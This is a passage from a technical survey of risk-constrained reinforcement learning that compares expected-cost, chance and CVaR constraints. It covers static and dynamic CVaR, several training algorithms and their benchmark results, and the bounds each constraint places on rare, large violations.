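A statement such as "at most 5% of episodes" doesn't specify which episodes to count. This choice matters even for the agent's own randomization. In the Mars example, a planner could use the full 0.1% allowance by choosing randomly between the landing plans in the first two rows, with an 8.6% probability of choosing the riskier one. This would shorten the expected drive by 0.6 meters. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) reports a similar reduction in a Mars landing problem, but notes that the constraint may fail for a person who knows the result of the draw. In the example above, a person who knows that the riskier plan was drawn would face a risk of 0.99%, almost ten times the limit.

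The probability also covers only the requirements the designer includes in it. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated rocket must descend within a cone above the landing site, but this applies only to the planned path, not to each randomly disturbed flight.

Differences between situations matter most in practice, as in the earlier example of easy and hard starts. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* gives the example of a planner who faces two equally likely contexts, A and B. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 and is always safe in A, but leads to a violation in 10% of cases in B. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and is always safe. If the 5% limit on violations applies to the average over contexts, the planner can use the cautious plan in both and earn 0.8, but all the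 violations occur in B. If the limit applies to each context separately, the planner must defer in B, and the average reward falls to 0.55.

The study tested this difference in a commercial wargame simulator with five air-strike scenarios. For each mission the agent makes one decision, which is either to choose a complete plan of routes, weapons and timing or to stand down. A mission counts as a violation if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, one returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or one enters closed airspace. A violation has a cost of 1 and any other mission a cost of 0, so the usual limit on expected cost is a chance constraint averaged over the scenarios. The researchers trained each algorithm on 8,000 missions with each of three seeds, then tested every policy on 200 new missions per scenario.

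HardNet-PPO, the study's own method, is designed to keep the violation rate within 5% in every scenario. Five classifiers predict the risk of each plan, and the agent may choose a plan only if all five predictions are 5% or less. During training it can also explore other plans, but one violation stops this exploration in that scenario for about 20 missions.

In the table, "recommended" means each policy's most probable plan, and "sampled" means plans drawn at random from the policy. The worst case is the highest violation rate of any policy in any single scenario.

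| Algorithm | Limit on | Reward | Recommended: overall | Recommended: worst case | Sampled: overall | Sampled: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | nothing | 0.686 | 44.2% | 100% | 42.9% | 99.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | average | 0.581 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| FOCOPS | average | 0.500 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 21.5% |
| CPO | average | 0.497 | 1.7% | 17.0% | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| HardNet-PPO | each scenario | 0.574 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

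A policy can meet the limit on average but exceed it in one scenario. One CPO policy's recommended plans led to violations in 3.4% of missions overall, within the limit, but all of these violations occurred in one scenario, where the rate was 17%. A version of PPO-Lagrangian that could not choose strike routes through closed airspace produced a similar policy, with violation rates of 3.9% overall and 19.5% in one scenario. HardNet-PPO kept the rate within 5% in all 15 combinations of scenario and seed, for both recommended and sampled plans, and earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian.

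On recommended plans alone, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS did as well as HardNet-PPO, so whether a limit on the average produces a bad scenario depends on the training run. Some of the violations among sampled plans occurred because the algorithms that limit the average had not converged after 8,000 missions.

HardNet-PPO also kept its violation rate low partly by standing down. In the two hardest scenarios, it found an effective plan with no test violations in only one of six cases, while unconstrained PPO did so in three. While PPO was learning those three plans, its violation rate peaked at between 65% and 71%, and HardNet-PPO's limit on exploration rules out rates that high. Because an agent that always stands down commits no violations and earns a reward of 0.34, the study recommends reporting how often a policy defers and what its missions achieve alongside its violation rate.

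## Limits on conditional value-at-risk

A CVaR constraint, CVaR(C) ≤ d, limits the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, so unlike a chance constraint, it accounts for the size of violations. In the two-action task with d = 25 and ε = 5%, it allows the risky action in at most 1.25% of episodes, compared with 5% under the chance constraint and 25% under the expected-cost constraint. At that limit, the worst 5% of episodes are the 1.25% that cost 100 and another 3.75% that cost nothing, for an average of 25.

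With the same d and ε, a policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the other two. CVaR is the average cost of the worst ε fraction of episodes, so it is at least the overall average, E[C], and at least VaR, the lowest cost in that fraction. The probability of a violation is often much lower than ε. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) derives this probability for several tail shapes. If the tail above VaR is exponential and CVaR equals d, the probability is ε/e, about 37% of ε. (The published theorem has 1 − ε where ε belongs.) Very large costs remain possible if they are rare enough, as the next section shows.

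### Costs that come in jumps

Some papers define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR. This works for continuous distributions, but benchmark costs are usually whole numbers, and many episodes can have a cost exactly equal to VaR. Take the invented cost table near the start, with ε lowered from 5% to 3%. In that table 1% of episodes cost 350 and 4% cost 50, so VaR is 50. The worst 3% of episodes are all of those that cost 350 and half of those that cost 50, and their average is

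(1 × 350 + 2 × 50) / 3 = 150.

Averaging every cost of 50 or more includes too many episodes and gives only 110, while averaging just the costs above 50 includes too few and gives 350.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses the "at or above" definition. But its algorithm avoids the error because it relies on a different formula that is correct with or without jumps.

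### A minimum over a threshold

Chow and colleagues take this formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, who published it in 2000. For any threshold η, let

H(η) = η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε.

CVaR is the minimum of H(η) over all η. As η increases, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(C > η)/ε. H therefore falls as long as more than a fraction ε of episodes cost more than η, and it stops falling once η reaches VaR. Every episode in the worst fraction ε costs at least VaR, and the second term of H(VaR) is the average excess over VaR among those episodes, so H(VaR) is their average cost.

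For the example with ε = 3%, the calculation goes as follows:

| Threshold η | Episodes costing more than η | Average excess over η | H(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10 | 333.3 |
| 10 | 15% | 6 | 210 |
| 20 | 5% | 4.5 | 170 |
| 50 | 1% | 3 | 150 |
| 350 | 0% | 0 | 350 |

The minimum is 150, at η = 50.

### Raising the probability of bad episodes

CVaR is also the highest average cost that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of trajectories, if no trajectory may become more than 1/ε times as likely:

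CVaR(C) = max E[ξC], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/ε and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies each trajectory's probability. With ε = 3%, the largest factor is 33.3. The adversary raises the probability of a cost of 350 from 1% to 33.3%, gives the remaining 66.7% to episodes that cost 50, and reduces the probability of all other episodes to zero. The average cost is again 150. With ε = 100%, the adversary can change nothing, so CVaR is the ordinary average cost. As ε approaches zero, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost. This dual form also connects CVaR to changes in the environment, which a later section covers.

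CVaR is a spectral risk measure, meaning a weighted average of the cost's quantiles in which the weights never decrease as the cost rises. CVaR gives a weight of 1/ε to the worst fraction ε of outcomes and zero to the rest, while the expected cost weights all outcomes equally. A designer who cares about both can combine them. In the example, half the expected cost plus half the CVaR gives a spectral risk of 80. VaR is not a spectral risk measure, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

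### Finding the best policy

The threshold formula turns a CVaR constraint into a more familiar problem. A policy meets the constraint if, for some η,

E[max(0, C − η)] ≤ ε(d − η).

For a fixed η, the CVaR constraint is an expected-cost constraint with a single cost, charged at the end of the episode and equal to any excess of the total cost over η. The policy must observe the cost so far, as it must under a chance constraint. Chow and colleagues track this cost with a variable that starts at η and is updated like the budget in Sauté RL. The earlier results on linear programs and multipliers then apply to the augmented problem.

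The outer problem is to find the η that allows the highest reward. If costs cannot be negative, only values between 0 and d need checking. In the two-action task, η = 0 allows the risky action in 1.25% of episodes and η = 10 allows it in 0.83%, so 0 is better. The best policy may have to randomize, as it does in this task, where the only feasible deterministic policy never takes the risky action. This conflicts with a result Chow and colleagues cite, that a deterministic policy is optimal under a CVaR constraint. A deterministic policy is enough when η and the multiplier are both fixed.

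In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) skip the outer search. Their "CVaR" constraint limits the expected excess over a threshold η chosen in advance. The true CVaR still can't exceed η plus the expected excess divided by ε, but a poorly chosen η makes the constraint stricter than necessary. With d = 25 and ε = 5%, fixing η at 20 limits the expected excess to 0.25, which rules out a policy that costs 25 in every episode, although its CVaR is exactly 25. They enforce the limit with a fixed penalty λ on each unit of excess, and prove that the expected excess is then at most the reward lost by never exceeding the threshold, divided by λ.

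Optimizing the policy and η together is not a linear program, because the excess, which depends on η, is multiplied by the outcome frequencies, which depend on the policy. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, write a CVaR problem for electricity grids as a bilinear program, which multiplies pairs of unknowns, and solve it to a global optimum. One of their examples is planning gas-fired backup for offshore wind. They argue that raising the penalty for cutting off customers does not fully capture the harm of rare, severe shortages or of several cuts in a row.

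### Two feasible policies can have an infeasible mixture

Under an expected-cost or chance constraint, an agent can choose at random between two feasible policies and remain within the limit. This is not true of CVaR. Let ε = 2% and d = 25, and consider two policies:

- The steady policy costs 25 in every episode, so its CVaR is 25.
- The rare-loss policy costs 500 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing. Its worst 2% of episodes have an average cost of 0.001 × 500 / 0.02 = 25.

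Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which policy to use. The worst 2% of episodes then consist of 0.05% that cost 500 and 1.95% that cost 25. Their average is (0.0005 × 500 + 0.0195 × 25) / 0.02 = 36.875, well above the limit. Under the rare-loss policy alone, most of the worst 2% were low-cost episodes, but in the mixture, episodes that cost 25 take their place.

The threshold formula gives another explanation. The steady policy satisfies the constraint only with η = 25, and the rare-loss policy only with η = 0. A mixture of two policies satisfies the constraint if both are feasible for the same η, but no η works for both of these. If they were the only policies available, an algorithm that adjusted η in small steps would find no feasible policy for η between 0 and 25 and could miss the better of the two.

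This example is consistent with the convexity of CVaR, which applies when costs are shared within an episode, as when an investor puts half of a fund into each of two assets. If every episode incurred half the cost of each policy, CVaR would be 25. When a coin toss selects the policy, each episode incurs the full cost of one policy, and CVaR is at least the average of the two policies' CVaRs.

Some of the training guarantees described earlier cover only a random mixture of stored policies, and that mixture might violate a CVaR limit even if every policy in it meets the limit. The argument for a zero duality gap also relies on mixing, so it holds for each fixed η but not for the CVaR constraint as a whole.

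### Total cost or one step at a time

So far, this section has discussed static CVaR, which applies to the total cost of an episode. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) distinguishes it from dynamic CVaR, which applies the measure again at every stage. The dynamic version works backward from the last step, replacing the average in the Bellman equation with a CVaR.

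Static and dynamic CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose an episode has two independent stages, each of which costs 100 with probability 5%. With ε = 5%, the static CVaR is 105, because nearly all of the worst 5% of episodes have only one bad stage. The dynamic CVaR is 200, the cost when both stages are bad, which happens in one episode out of 400. With ten such stages, the dynamic CVaR is 1,000, a cost that occurs in about one episode out of ten trillion. A limit on dynamic CVaR is therefore hard to interpret as a limit on the worst 5% of episodes.

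The advantage of dynamic CVaR is time consistency, which means that an agent has no reason to abandon its original plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly. Static CVaR is not time-consistent. Suppose a robot gets stuck in 5% of episodes and has no costs in the rest. Once stuck, it can call for help at a cost of 50, or try to free itself, which costs 100 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. The limit on static CVaR is 45, with ε = 5%, so the limit applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Before the episode starts, planning to call for help has a CVaR of 50 and breaks the limit, while planning to try to escape has a CVaR of 40 and meets it. If CVaR is recalculated once the robot is stuck, trying to escape has a CVaR of 100 and calling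 for help still has 50, so the robot now has a reason to abandon its plan and call for help.

Before the episode, the better plan is for the robot to try to free itself if it gets stuck. The worst 5% of episodes are those in which it gets stuck, and their average cost is 40 if it tries to free itself and 50 if it calls for help. Once the robot is stuck, however, a new calculation with ε = 5% gives a CVaR of 100 for trying to free itself and 50 for calling for help. An agent that follows the new calculation always calls for help when stuck, so its CVaR over all episodes is 50, which exceeds the original limit and makes its policy infeasible.

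### Tracking the risk level

Once the robot is stuck, its risk level should rise from 5% to 100%, because it is already in one of the worst 5% of episodes and should now consider the average over everything that can still happen. In the dual form, whenever the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the risk level in that state is also multiplied by ξ. Here the adversary makes getting stuck 20 times as likely, so the risk level becomes 20 × 5% = 100%.

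*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) based an algorithm on this rule. The algorithm adds the current risk level to the state instead of the accumulated cost. This was attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated cost may have no upper bound. A single calculation was also supposed to give the best policy for every initial ε.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can return a suboptimal policy no matter how finely it divides the range of risk levels. The original proof assumed a saddle point that may not exist. A similar decomposition does work for VaR.

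Godbout and Durand (2025) explain the failure in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The rule is correct for evaluating a policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, but it can fail when the risk level also determines the action. In the example of Hau and colleagues, the agent reaches a decision state in half of all episodes and must choose one of three actions there. The initial risk level is 50%. The algorithm calculates that the level is still 50% in the decision state, where its policy takes action 2. But with that action, the worst half of episodes are exactly those that pass through the decision state, so the level there should be 100%. At 100%, the same policy would take action 1, so no risk level is consistent with both the action and its consequences.

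The error can make the policy look safer than it is, but never riskier. Under a CVaR constraint, the algorithm could therefore accept a policy that exceeds the limit.

Godbout and Durand also prove that, in this example, no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every initial ε. Action 2 is best for an initial ε of 25%, action 3 for 50% and action 1 for 75%. In all three cases the correct risk level in the decision state is 50%, so one policy would have to take three different actions at the same state and risk level. The proof covers deterministic policies and applies to any algorithm that seeks a single such policy. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level, as methods that track accumulated cost already do.

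### Learning the threshold, the policy and the multiplier

Chow and colleagues' main algorithm learns η along with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ. In the notation used here, each update has four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes under the current policy.
2. Raise η if more than a fraction ε of the episodes cost at least η, and lower it if fewer do. This moves η toward the policy's VaR.
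3. Change the policy to increase the average of each episode's reward minus (λ/ε)·max(0, C − η).
4. Change λ in proportion to the estimated H(η) − d, without letting it fall below zero.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that η adapts fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and if some policy is strictly feasible, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. They also give actor-critic versions, which track the cost so far. In these versions, a second learned function, the critic, predicts future costs, so the policy can change after every step.

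In one experiment by Chow and colleagues, a buyer must purchase an item within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with probability 65% and otherwise halves, and waiting costs 0.1. The limit was 3, with ε = 5%. They trained each agent on batches of 500,000 episodes and tested it on 10,000.

| Training method | Constraint | Average cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.464 |
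| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 2.058 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 4.006 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, η updated every step | CVaR | 1.326 | 2.145 |

All three CVaR-constrained agents met the limit, but the policy gradient agent's costs were almost always close to 2, which is 70% above the unconstrained agent's average. The actor-critic agents had a similar CVaR at a much lower average cost, perhaps because they observed the cost so far. The chance-constrained actor-critic agent met its own limit, with a VaR of 2.3, but had a higher average cost and a higher CVaR than the unconstrained agent.

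All the CVaR-constrained agents had a CVaR below the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optima. They suggest mixing the constrained policy with the unconstrained one until CVaR reaches the limit, and justify this by the convexity of CVaR. The suggestion works because CVaR changes continuously with the proportions of the mixture, not because CVaR is convex. Mixing can raise CVaR above the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, so the right share for the unconstrained policy may be smaller than linear interpolation suggests.

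The other experiment used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website and required the 5% of visitors with the fewest clicks to average at least 0.12 clicks. The unconstrained policy gradient agent averaged 0.037 clicks for these visitors and 0.396 overall. With the constraint, the averages were 0.126 and 0.287, so the company would lose more than a quarter of its clicks to meet the limit.

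Ying and colleagues use the same kind of Lagrangian within PPO, but constrain the worst returns instead of a separate cost. Their algorithm changes the limit during training based on recent returns, so the designer does not fix it in advance.

### Critics that predict a distribution

Learning from whole episodes is wasteful because only those that cost more than η carry a penalty. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), by Yang and colleagues, trains a critic to predict the whole distribution of future cost after each action. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The critic predicts quantiles of the cost. For the 95% quantile, for example, the training loss is 0.95 for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too high. The average loss is lowest when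 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction. Averaging the quantiles in the top fraction ε gives an estimate of CVaR, and the policy is trained to maximize expected reward minus λ times this estimate.

The critic estimates CVaR from the current state onward, with the same ε in every state. So in the example of the stuck robot, it would favor calling for help, even though that breaks the limit on the whole episode. WCSAC and its successors are practical approximations to a static CVaR constraint, so an evaluator still needs to measure CVaR over complete episodes.

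Errors in the critic also matter more in the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε, or about 4.5δ when ε = 5%.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, try to reduce bias in the critic. A standard critic learns from one observed step plus its own prediction for the rest of the episode, so errors in its predictions can feed back into its training. Their critic combines predictions based on one, two, three and more observed steps. They constrain the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, rather than CVaR itself; the two are equal if costs are normally distributed. On Safety Gym tasks, their agents committed 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method.

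### Why cautious agents explore too little

A CVaR constraint makes fewer policies feasible and can also keep the agent from finding those that remain. The critic's estimates are poor early in training, and if the critic overestimates the cost of a safe route, the agent avoids that route and never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. This happens more easily when the agent gives more weight to bad outcomes.

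McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4 but earns less reward. With a cost limit of 5 and ε = 5%, only the long route satisfies the CVaR constraint, although the short route's average cost is also below 5. They trained each method with ten seeds.

| Chance of a guard | Method | Runs that learned the long route | Average steps needed |
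|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

A failed run counts as 500,000 steps. An agent with an ordinary expected-cost constraint took the short route every time. In the maze shown in the paper, the WCSAC agent that failed took neither route.

ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic) is McCarthy and colleagues' remedy. It separates two kinds of uncertainty. The spread of the predicted quantiles reflects randomness in the environment, about which the agent should stay cautious. Disagreement between several independently trained critics reflects the agent's own ignorance, which exploration can reduce. ORAC is optimistic only about ignorance:

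1. It estimates reward as the critics' average plus a multiple of their disagreement.
2. It estimates each cost quantile as the average minus a multiple of the disagreement, and calculates CVaR from these lower quantiles.
3. It shifts the agent's next action toward a higher optimistic reward and a lower optimistic CVaR. The cost has less weight if the optimistic CVaR is below the limit and more if it is above.

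The agent uses these shifted actions only to collect experience, and the policy it will later deploy learns from that experience in the usual cautious way. Once the critics' estimates for a route agree, the optimism about that route disappears. Even so, the researchers had to add a small reward in one corner of the maze because agents in early tests did not explore the long route enough.

The benefit was smaller in Safety-Gymnasium. McCarthy and colleagues used a limit of 10, episodes of 400 steps and ten seeds, and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes. SAC-Lagrangian is the version that constrains expected cost, so its training was the same in both rows.

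| Method | ε | Goal: reward | Goal: CVaR | Button: reward | Button: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 50% | 35.1 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC | 50% | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 50% | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25% | 35.1 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 25% | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 25% | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

Both CVaR methods greatly reduced the cost of the worst episodes, and on the goal task they lost less than a tenth of the reward. However, ORAC exceeded the limit on the button task with ε = 25%. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are mostly within the variation between seeds. Agents seem to settle near a CVaR limit much as they do near a limit on average cost. The eight CVaR values for WCSAC and ORAC lie between 87% and 127% of the limit, while their average costs were only 3.9 to 6.7.

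Caution reduced reward more in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent keeps a building comfortable while reducing its demand on the grid. Random power outages test whether the agent has stored enough energy. With a limit of 720 and ε = 5%, WCSAC had a CVaR of 700 and ORAC 703, compared with 861 for SAC-Lagrangian. WCSAC's reward was −1,418, ORAC's −1,299 and SAC-Lagrangian's −606, so ORAC's better exploration recovered only a small part of the lost reward. SAC-Lagrangian is an imperfect comparison because its average cost of 773 exceeded even the weaker limit on expected cost. McCarthy and colleagues also warn that ORAC does not guarantee safety while the agent is exploring.

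### Adding noise to the critics

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), by Keswani and colleagues, encourages exploration by training several reward critics and adding random noise to every update of their parameters, a technique known as Langevin dynamics. The noise keeps the critics from converging on the same mistaken estimate. In an ablation, the noisy updates gave higher returns and less variable costs than a standard optimizer. The same noise in the cost critic made its CVaR estimates inaccurate and led to constraint violations, so the researchers trained that critic without it.

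SL-SAC also changes how the multiplier λ is updated. WCSAC uses the critic's estimate of CVaR, so the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail. SL-SAC instead calculates CVaR from the total costs of recent episodes. The multiplier then depends on static CVaR, but the policy still learns from a critic that applies the same ε in every state.

Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds. Its average cost was below 25 on all ten tasks and the lowest of six methods on seven, counting one tie. On the ant speed task it also had the highest return, 3,104 at an average cost of 3.57, compared with 2,846 and 10.60 for WCSAC. It did less well on navigation tasks. On a circling task with the point robot, its return was 46.74 at an average cost of 19.17, compared with 69.57 and 4.02 for a version of TD3 with an expected-cost constraint.

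The main results give average costs rather than CVaR, so they don't show whether SL-SAC met the constraint it was trained on. In a separate test, Keswani and colleagues varied ε between 20% and 100%. Smaller values lowered the average cost during training without a clear loss of reward. At ε = 100%, where the constraint is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, costs were often near or above the limit.

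In a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, Keswani and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on the cost of collisions and leaving the road. Every method finished above it. SL-SAC came closest, and they attribute its remaining cost to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. If they are right, no policy could have met the limit, and λ would have kept rising for as long as training continued.

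## How large a rare violation each constraint leaves possible

A feasible policy can still produce episodes that cost far more than the limit d. If costs cannot be negative and M is larger than d, such as 100d, the largest possible probability that an episode costs M or more is d/M under an expected-cost constraint, ε under a chance constraint and εd/M under a CVaR constraint.

### Deriving the three bounds

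Episodes that cost at least M contribute at least M·P(C ≥ M) to the average cost, and the other episodes cannot lower it because costs are nonnegative. An average of at most d therefore requires P(C ≥ M) ≤ d/M, which is Markov's inequality. For M above d, a policy reaches this bound if it costs exactly M with probability d/M and nothing otherwise.

Under a chance constraint, P(C ≥ M) is at most ε, because every episode that costs at least M also costs more than d. A policy that costs M with probability ε and nothing otherwise reaches this bound, however large M is.

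Under the CVaR limit, fewer than a fraction ε of episodes can cost M or more, because otherwise the worst fraction ε would average at least M, which is above d. All such episodes therefore fall within the worst fraction ε and contribute at least M·P(C ≥ M)/ε to its average. This average can be at most d, so P(C ≥ M) ≤ εd/M. A policy attains this bound if its episodes cost M with probability εd/M and 0 otherwise, which gives a CVaR of d.

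The table gives the bounds for d = 25 and ε = 2%.

| Cost of at least M | Expected-cost limit | Chance constraint | CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1,250 | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 25,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |

In a million episodes, the number that cost 25,000 or more could average up to 1,000 under the expected-cost limit, up to 20,000 under the chance constraint and up to 20 under the CVaR limit.

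The first two bounds are equal at M = d/ε, which is 1,250 here. The chance constraint allows fewer large violations than the expected-cost limit when M is below this value, and more when M is above it. The second case cannot occur in Safety Gym at this ε, because a 1,000-step episode has a cost of at most 1,000.

When costs are non-negative, a limit on average cost also caps the probability of a large loss, and the cap is a tenth as high for a loss ten times as large. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025) therefore overstate the problem in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* when they write that such a limit offers no protection against improbable, high-impact losses. Of the three constraints, only the chance constraint ignores how far the cost exceeds its threshold.

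In *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) study this difference by multiplying a position's losses until the position is unacceptable under a risk measure. If a policy has a cost of 1 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, multiplying its costs by k breaks the CVaR limit once k passes 50 and the expected-cost limit once k passes 2,500, but never breaks the chance constraint.

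Herdegen and colleagues also show that CVaR can fail this test when gains offset losses. If the cost function includes credits (negative costs), a policy could cost 25,000 in 1% of episodes and −24,950 in the rest. The worst 2% of episodes would average 25. A designer who wants the bounds above should keep credits out of the cost function.

### Choosing the limit as well as the measure

For any loss size M, the CVaR constraint's upper bound on the probability of that loss is ε times the expected-cost constraint's bound. Both bounds are proportional to 1/M, so a CVaR limit, like an expected-cost limit, allows a loss of any size if it is rare enough. With d = 25 and ε = 2%, a policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint may incur a cost of 25 billion in one episode out of 50 billion.

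A low enough limit on the average gives the same protection against large losses. The worst fraction ε of episodes contributes ε·CVaR(C) to the average cost, which gives an inequality that Keswani and colleagues also state:

CVaR(C) ≤ E[C]/ε.

An average of at most 25 therefore implies a CVaR of at most 1,250, so adding a CVaR limit of 1,250 has no effect. An average of at most 0.5 implies a CVaR of at most 25.

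The two limits in that last case are not equivalent, because a policy that costs 25 in every episode meets the CVaR limit but has 50 times the permitted average. A CVaR limit allows higher ordinary costs than a very low limit on the average does. This difference does not arise in the two-action task, where the safe action costs nothing, so both limits allow the risky action in at most 0.5% of episodes.

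Some experiments suggest that stricter control of average cost can replace a tail measure. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested trained agents on Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 100 episodes each and checked whether the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was at most 25. On two speed-limit tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, agents with an ordinary penalty on average cost met this standard with all three seeds when the penalty was high enough. Lagrangian agents trained with lower limits on average cost also met it, though with only one seed.

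The Basel Committee replaced VaR at ε = 1% with CVaR at ε = 2.5% for banks' market risk (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020, *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*). For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The new rule is therefore stricter mainly for portfolios with heavier tails.

### What one more unit of cost costs the agent

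Leaving out constants, the Lagrangian subtracts a different penalty from each episode's reward under each constraint:

- Expected cost: λC.
- Chance: λ if C > d, and otherwise nothing.
- CVaR: (λ/ε)·max(0, C − η), where η is the threshold that training moves toward VaR.

The table shows the penalty for one more unit of cost. The multiplier λ takes a different value under each constraint, so penalties can be compared only within a column.

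| Episode cost so far | Expected cost | Chance | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below η | λ | 0 | 0 |
| Between η and d | λ | 0 | λ/ε |
| At d | λ | λ, once | λ/ε |
| Above d | λ | 0 | λ/ε |

An expected-cost limit gives the agent the same reason to avoid the first unit of cost as the ten-thousandth, while a chance constraint gives it a reason to avoid only the unit that takes the total over d. The CVaR penalty is zero for costs up to η and rises at a constant rate above it, which is 50λ per unit when ε is 2%.

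If η is zero, the CVaR penalty has the same shape as the expected-cost penalty. This happens in the two-action task, where the penalty is 0.01 per unit of cost under either constraint.

None of these constraints gives a larger violation more weight per unit of cost. When costs are far above d, one episode that costs 25,000 counts about as much toward an expected-cost or CVaR limit as ten episodes that cost 2,500 each. Under a chance constraint, the single episode counts only a tenth as much as the ten together.

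### When an optimizer uses the permitted tail

The bounds give the largest probability a constraint allows. Whether a reward-maximizing agent comes near them depends on how much reward it can gain from rare, large violations.

Suppose an agent can replace the safe action with any of three others. The table shows the largest share of episodes in which each constraint allows each action on its own, again with d = 25 and ε = 2%. Each replacement adds 1 unit of reward, so this share is also the gain in average reward.

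| Action | Expected-cost limit | Chance constraint | CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 100 every time | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Costs 25,000 with probability 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Costs 25,000 with probability 1% | 10% | 100% | 0.2% |

The gamble with a 0.1% chance of a loss is worth taking under all three constraints. Its average cost is 25, so it yields four times as much reward per unit of average cost as the action that always costs 100. An agent with an expected-cost limit takes the gamble in every episode, so its probability of a loss equals the bound d/M.

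The gamble has a 1% chance of costing 25,000, so its average cost is 250. If the only alternative is an action that always costs 100, agents with an expected-cost or CVaR limit choose that action and never incur the cost of 25,000. An agent with a chance constraint takes the gamble every time, and its average cost is ten times what the expected-cost limit would allow.

These results assume that the loss does not reduce the agent's own reward, as when somebody else bears it. If it did, the agent would have less reason to risk a large violation. For example, if incurring a cost of 25,000 also wrecked the robot and lost the agent 2,000 units of reward, even the rarer gamble would lose 1 unit on average, and the agent would avoid it without any constraint.

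Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, study this case for a trader who may lose a job and a reputation but does not bear the bank's losses. They model the trader with a utility function that falls more and more slowly as losses grow. They prove that, in many standard market models, a CVaR limit does not reduce the utility this trader can achieve.

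The proof uses a payoff with a moderate gain in nearly every outcome and an enormous loss in a tiny fraction α of them. As α shrinks, the loss grows fast enough to keep CVaR at its limit. The trader is in effect selling insurance against the worst market outcomes, and in these models the price of this insurance, per unit of expected loss, rises without bound as the outcomes become more extreme. The trader can therefore collect more money at the same CVaR by making the loss rarer and larger.

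The same strategy works in a CMDP if the reward per unit of expected cost keeps rising as violations become rarer and larger. With finitely many states and actions and a fixed episode length, reward and cost are both bounded, so the gain cannot grow forever. It can still be large, as with the gamble in the table.

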